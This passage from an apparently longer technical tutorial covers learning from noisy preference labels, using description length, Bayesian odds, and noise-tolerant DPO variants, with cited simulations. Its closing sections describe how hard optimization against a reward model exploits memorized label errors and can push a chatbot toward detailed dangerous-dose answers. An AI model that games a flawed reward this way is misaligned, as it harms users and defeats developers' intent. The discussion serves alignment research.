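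Trim-K doesn't need to identify any false labels, and its guarantee holds for every possible set of up to K flips. However, it removes the comparisons whose answers differ most, which may be the most informative ones in the dataset. Yang and colleagues account for this by splitting the total error into the part that trimming causes on clean data and the part caused by flips that remain after trimming.

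The general formula for the total adds up the potential harm of all K removed comparisons, then adds further terms. The first sum alone equals the most that K flips could change the training gradient of ordinary DPO, so the formula by itself gives no assurance that trimming helps. Trimming therefore helps only when the remaining comparisons give the model much the same information as the removed ones. In the experiments, it helped most when the attacker had concentrated the flips on the comparisons that trimming removes.

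## When should a learner fit every pattern, and when should it allow for noise?

Suppose the film site offers the viewer one film at a time, and the viewer watches or skips it. After 64 offers, the 120-minute limit explains every response except six, in which the viewer watched a longer film. A learner can treat these six as errors or add exceptions to the rule until it fits every response. Under the minimum description length principle, the learner chooses by encoding the viewer's responses to a known list of films as a message that states a rule and then corrects its wrong predictions. The best rule makes the whole message shortest, so an extra clause belongs in the rule only if it saves more bits of correction than it takes to write down.

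### The price of an exception

In an efficient code, reporting an event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If the learner assumes a flip rate of ε, a response that agrees with the rule costs −log₂(1 − ε) bits and one that contradicts it costs −log₂ ε. Explaining an exception therefore saves

log₂((1 − ε)/ε)

bits. At ε = 0.1, an explained exception becomes nine times as probable, which saves log₂ 9 = 3.2 bits. But singling out one response among 64 takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A clause such as "except for the 41st film" costs more than it saves, so the learner should treat a lone exception as noise.

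A clause that covers several exceptions is worth adding if it saves more bits than it takes to state. If five of the six long films came on Saturdays, the clause "long films are fine on Saturdays" saves 15.8 bits. The number of bits needed to state it depends on how many other clauses the learner could have used. If the site records 16 features of each offer, picking out the day of the week takes 4 bits and picking out Saturday takes another 2.8, or 6.8 in total. If the viewer also skipped two long films on Saturdays, those choices contradict the clause, and the net saving falls to three exceptions, or 9.5 bits.

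The answer depends heavily on the assumed error rate.

| Assumed ε | Bits saved per exception | Is one exception among 64 worth singling out? | Net exceptions that pay for the Saturday clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.6 | Yes | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | No | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | No | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | No | 6 |

Singling out one response among n is worthwhile only when (1 − ε)/ε is greater than n, that is, when ε is below 1/(n + 1). The learner must therefore expect less than about one error in the whole record. For 64 responses, the threshold is 1.5 per cent.

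A learner can also estimate ε from the record. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, analyse a rule that counts the bits needed to specify which k of the n responses are exceptions, given by log₂ of the number of ways to pick k out of n. Specifying six exceptions among 64 responses takes 26.2 bits and specifying one takes 6, so explaining the five Saturdays saves 20.2 bits. Each exception the learner explains lowers the estimate of ε, so each one left unexplained adds more bits. Going from six exceptions to five saves 3.3 bits, while removing the last one saves 6.

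### The same trade-off as probability, bias and variance

Bayesian model comparison gives the same answer using probabilities instead of bits. A rule that takes L bits to state has a prior probability of 2^(−L), so adding bits corresponds to multiplying probabilities. The 6.8-bit Saturday clause starts with odds of 1 to 112, because it is one of 16 × 7 possibilities. At ε = 0.1, each exception it explains multiplies the odds by nine. After two exceptions, the odds are 81 to 112, and after three they are about 6.5 to 1 in favour.

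The shortest message corresponds to the most probable rule, but a Bayesian learner doesn't have to commit to one rule. After two exceptions, the rule with the clause has a probability of 42 per cent and the plain limit has 58 per cent. The site can average the two rules' predictions, weighted by these probabilities, and predict a 44 per cent chance that the viewer will watch a long film next Saturday.

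Statisticians often describe this trade-off as one between bias and variance. Suppose the viewer watches 10 per cent of the long films offered on other days, and the site knows this figure accurately. Using it for Saturdays too introduces bias if Saturdays are different. Estimating a separate Saturday rate removes the bias but adds variance, because a few stray clicks can shift the estimate. If the true Saturday rate is 40 per cent, the general figure has a squared error of 0.09, while a separate estimate from k offers has an expected squared error of 0.24/k. The separate estimate is therefore better from the third offer on. If the true rate is 15 per cent, the separate estimate needs more than 51 offers to do better.

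### When equal weights are too lenient

A learner can give each bit used to describe its rule the same weight as each bit used to correct the rule's mistakes. This works if the deviations are noise. Zhu and Srebro note that, with random label errors, such a learner eventually reaches the lowest possible error, although no single amount of data is enough for every problem. If the errors depend on other features, the learner can settle on a worse rule however much data it has. In that case, when the best rule contradicts 10 per cent of the labels, the learned rule can contradict 28 per cent of new ones.

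This happens in an artificial example with one good feature and infinitely many poor ones, each of which makes errors independently. With so many candidates, some poor feature matches every recorded label by luck. Naming that feature eventually takes fewer bits than listing the exceptions to the good one.

Zhu and Srebro's remedy is to multiply the length of the rule by a weight that grows with the data, ideally roughly as the square root of the number of choices. For 10,000 choices and a 20-bit rule, the weight would be about 17 by their formula, though the theory doesn't fix the constant. At ε = 0.1, the learner would then add the Saturday clause only after 38 net exceptions instead of three. This protects against coincidences, but with one film a week the site would overlook a real Saturday habit for about nine months.

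Fitting every label can also make a learner less accurate. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, study an idealized learner that picks the shortest computer program consistent with every label. When each label is flipped at random with probability ε, the program's error on new recorded labels approaches 2ε(1 − ε), compared with ε for the true rule. At ε = 0.1, that is 18 per cent against 10. The program is then wrong about what the person actually prefers 10 per cent of the time.

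The damage comes from how the program stores the exceptions. A program that listed them individually would predict new choices as accurately as the true rule does, because new choices rarely match the list. But identifying each exception in detail makes the program long. A shorter program combines the true rule with a random-looking function that happens to reverse the right training labels. On new choices, that function reverses the rule's answers at the same rate, with no basis for doing so.

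### What tolerance costs when nothing is wrong

A learner that allows for errors can also do worse than an ordinary one when the choices contain no errors. In the RW-DPO simulations with randomly placed flips, Luo and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true feature weights, divided by the size of the true weights. This measure includes mistakes about both the strength and the direction of a preference.

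| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 |
| RW-DPO | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.285 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 0.239 | 0.443 | 0.612 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.300 |
| Flip-aware likelihood | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.289 |
| Unbiased loss (rDPO) | 0.445 | 0.219 | 0.303 |
| Dropping the worst-fitting labels | 0.722 | 0.304 | 0.304 |

With no flips, DPO matches a learner told which labels are correct, because the two are then the same method. RW-DPO comes close because it gives each choice full weight unless the choice clearly conflicts with the model's prediction. The flip-aware likelihood and rDPO have larger errors with clean labels than with 10 per cent of labels flipped.

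The extra error probably comes from tuning. Luo and colleagues chose each method's settings from a short list, and they attribute the error to assuming a positive flip rate. The flip-aware likelihood is the ordinary loss at ε = 0, so it would have matched DPO if the list had included zero. Assuming ε = 0.1 when there are no flips turns an 80 per cent preference into 87.5 per cent, which makes its score gap 40 per cent too large, and turns a 90 per cent preference into a certainty. rDPO is probably affected more because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Dropping labels also exaggerates preferences, because it removes the choices that show a preference is less than certain.

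Most of this harm therefore comes from assuming the wrong rate. A developer who tunes ε should include zero among the values to try. Making no allowance for flipped labels is also harmful, since ordinary DPO's error more than doubles when 10 per cent of labels are flipped.

### Checking on held-out choices

It is easy to count the bits in a Saturday clause, but not in a preference spread over billions of network weights. The prequential code avoids this problem by training a model on the first block of choices, predicting the next block, then retraining and repeating the process. The total loss on these predictions is the length of the message. The lower the probability the model assigned to a stray click before seeing it, the more bits the click adds, and memorizing it afterwards removes none of them.

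Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, compared this length with the final model's loss on the same labels. On two image collections, the difference correlated with the gap between training and test performance at above 0.9. They did not test preference data. A simpler check is to set some choices aside once and test the model on them.

Those choices contain errors too. If each is flipped at random with probability ε, a true accuracy of *a* appears as ε + *a*(1 − 2ε), so even a perfect model scores 1 − ε, or 80 per cent at ε = 0.2. Subtracting ε from the score and dividing by 1 − 2ε recovers the true accuracy. A score clearly above 1 − ε suggests that the assumed ε is too high, that test choices leaked into training, or that the model has learned a pattern in the errors.

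The ceiling on a model's measured accuracy is higher than the rate at which people repeat their answers, because a repeated answer has a second chance of error that a perfect model would not have. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 72.8 per cent accuracy on "much better" verdicts from people outside the training data, and people chose the same side again in 73.9 per cent of such cases. The model could look almost perfect if that repeat rate were taken as the ceiling, but the rate implies an ε of 0.15, which puts the ceiling at about 85 per cent and the model's true accuracy at about 83 per cent. A language model asked directly to judge the answers scored 59.6 per cent, or about 64 after the same correction, so the true gap between the two models is about 19 points instead of 13. These corrections are rough, because the retest included only 46 such verdicts and is compatible with a ceiling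 anywhere from about 72 to 91 per cent.

Label errors that are equally likely on every pair don't change the ranking of models on average. But if some pairs have more errors than others, the test gives those pairs less weight, which can change the ranking. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with an error rate of 5 per cent, and half are close, with an error rate of 40 per cent. Model A is right on 90 per cent of clear pairs and 70 per cent of close ones, so its true accuracy is 80 per cent. Model B is right on 80 per cent of clear pairs and 84 per cent of close ones, so its true accuracy is 82 per cent. On the noisy labels, though, A scores 70 per cent and B scores 67 per cent. A developer who cares mostly about clear preferences may accept the noisy ranking.

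Patterned deviations can do more harm because a model can score better by copying the errors. Suppose the viewer now chooses between a short film and a long one, and the true rule always favours the short one. One long film in five has a striking poster and is clicked 60 per cent of the time, while the others are clicked 2 per cent of the time. A model that always predicts the short film scores 86.4 per cent on the recorded clicks. One that predicts the long film whenever its poster is striking scores 90.4 per cent, although it gets a fifth of the viewer's preferences wrong. About 100 careful labels, such as ratings given after watching, would easily reveal the 20-point difference in true accuracy.

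### Real exceptions that look like noise

The strongest reason to fit choices exactly is that a learner that allows for noise may dismiss a real preference as a mistake. A viewer's only opera, a reviewer's objection to one dangerous answer, and the first choice after a change of mind all contradict the rule that fits the person's other choices, just as a slip would. Exact fitting also needs fewer choices to learn the rule when none of them is wrong.

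Labels from different sources can have different values of ε. Suppose several people have reviewed each label in a set of safety examples, and the developer estimates that one in 1,000 is still wrong. Explaining an exception from this set saves 10 bits, compared with 3.2 for an ordinary choice at ε = 0.1. The learner can then add a clause for a single reviewed objection without also adding one for a single stray click.

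When a person's preferences change, the rule needs a clause saying when. If the viewer's limit rises to 150 minutes, stating when it changed takes 6 bits for 64 responses, and choosing the new limit from seven candidates takes 2.8. At ε = 0.1, three contradictions in a row are enough to justify these 8.8 extra bits. A Bayesian learner that assumes a constant limit reacts much more slowly. If 20 earlier responses favoured 120 minutes over 150, it needs 20 contradictory ones just to regard the two limits as equally likely. An exact learner can't tell a change from a slip, but it shows immediately that something needs explaining.

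### A few choices from one careful person

Suppose someone makes 30 considered choices with an error rate of 2 per cent, about the rate implied by people's repeated answers to easy gambles. Identifying one exception takes 4.9 bits and saves 5.6, so the learner should take even a single exception seriously. It still shouldn't fit every choice exactly, because the chance of at least one error in 30 choices is 45 per cent. Allowing for this error rate makes an efficient search only about 16 per cent longer.

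With so few choices, the best response to an exception is to ask about it again. If the person gives the same answer and errors are independent, the two answers together save 11.2 bits, more than twice the number needed to encode the exception.

For a language model, the value of a small dataset also depends on how clearly the model separates the alternatives. In simulations with 200 to 2,000 training examples, Im and Li found that larger samples kept accuracy high at higher flip rates. They suggest measuring the distance between the model's average representations of the two groups before training, and using a noise-tolerant method such as Dr. DPO if the groups are poorly separated. They give no cut-off for that distance and didn't test whether switching methods would help.

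### Millions of clicks

If a learner's job is to predict clicks, it should fit almost any real pattern once it has enough data. Estimating one extra weight from n choices adds roughly ½ log₂ n bits to the description of the data, which is about 12 bits for ten million clicks. A feature that is present in half the pairs and only moves the rate of stray clicks from 7.5 to 7.7 per cent shortens that description by about 100 bits.

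If the goal is to infer what people want, the criterion is a problem because a weight on striking posters can improve the score as readily as a weight on westerns. Spending money to randomize posters or collect later ratings will probably help more here than a more elaborate correction for random flips.

A site with ten million clicks may still have only 40 from a particular viewer. The numbers that describe that viewer are estimated from those 40 clicks, so they need regularization even though the weights shared by all viewers don't. The site can also use evidence from other people. If many viewers watch long films on Saturdays, the clause for that habit takes fewer bits to state for the next viewer, and fewer exceptions are enough to justify it.

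### A rare but important preference

Description length depends on how often a clause improves a prediction, not on how much the improvement matters. Suppose one comparison in 5,000 is about whether a chatbot should give a detailed answer about a dangerous drug dose. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons then contains two of them, along with about 1,000 wrong labels if ε = 0.1. If both contradict a general preference for detail, a clause that explains them saves only 6.3 bits, which may be less than the clause itself adds. Methods that drop the labels with the highest loss would probably discard both.

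The learner can account for the stakes when it acts, without changing its probability estimate. Suppose a single objection supports a clause with prior odds of 1 to 112. At ε = 0.1, the objection raises the clause's probability to 7 per cent, so the objection is probably an error. But if ignoring a real objection would do 100 times as much harm as respecting a mistaken one, the chatbot should respect any objection with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

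Falsely assuming a tiny ε for the whole dataset would also preserve the objection, but the learner would then fit the 1,000 errors as well. It is better to collect more labels on the rare topic and have someone review them. Ten consistent labels would save 31.7 bits at ε = 0.1, and the developer could seek them out without collecting another 50,000 ordinary comparisons.

### A reward model that will be optimized hard

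Isolated mistakes in a reward model may do little harm when it only ranks a few ordinary answers. They are more dangerous under optimization, which searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose the model has memorized some wrong labels, and one answer in 1,000 is bad but scores too high. If a program picks the highest-scoring of 20 answers, there is a 2 per cent chance that at least one of them is overrated this way. With 1,000 answers, the chance is 63 per cent. The mistakes barely lower held-out accuracy, since only about one comparison in 500 involves such an answer.

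This favours allowing for random errors, with regularization to keep scores finite where there is little data. But assuming too high an ε also produces extreme scores, because it turns moderate preferences into near certainties. It is also dangerous to smooth away real exceptions. If the reward model learns that people like detailed answers but not that they object to dangerous doses, training will push the chatbot to give detail about those doses too. Reviewed safety labels therefore need a separate, low ε, even when the developer assumes more noise in ordinary labels.

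Held-out accuracy is a weak guide to how good the trained model's answers will be. In Luo and colleagues' language-model experiment, label smoothing had the lowest win rate at all three flip rates but the highest average accuracy on clean test pairs, at 66.2 per cent, compared with 63.0 for RW-DPO. That experiment used DPO, so it doesn't show what happens when training strongly optimizes answers for a reward model's score. Im and Li also leave open whether their guarantees extend to reinforcement learning, where the model's own answers change what it trains on. A developer should therefore have people compare the model's answers at several stages of optimization, and stop training when the reward keeps rising but people's approval doesn't.
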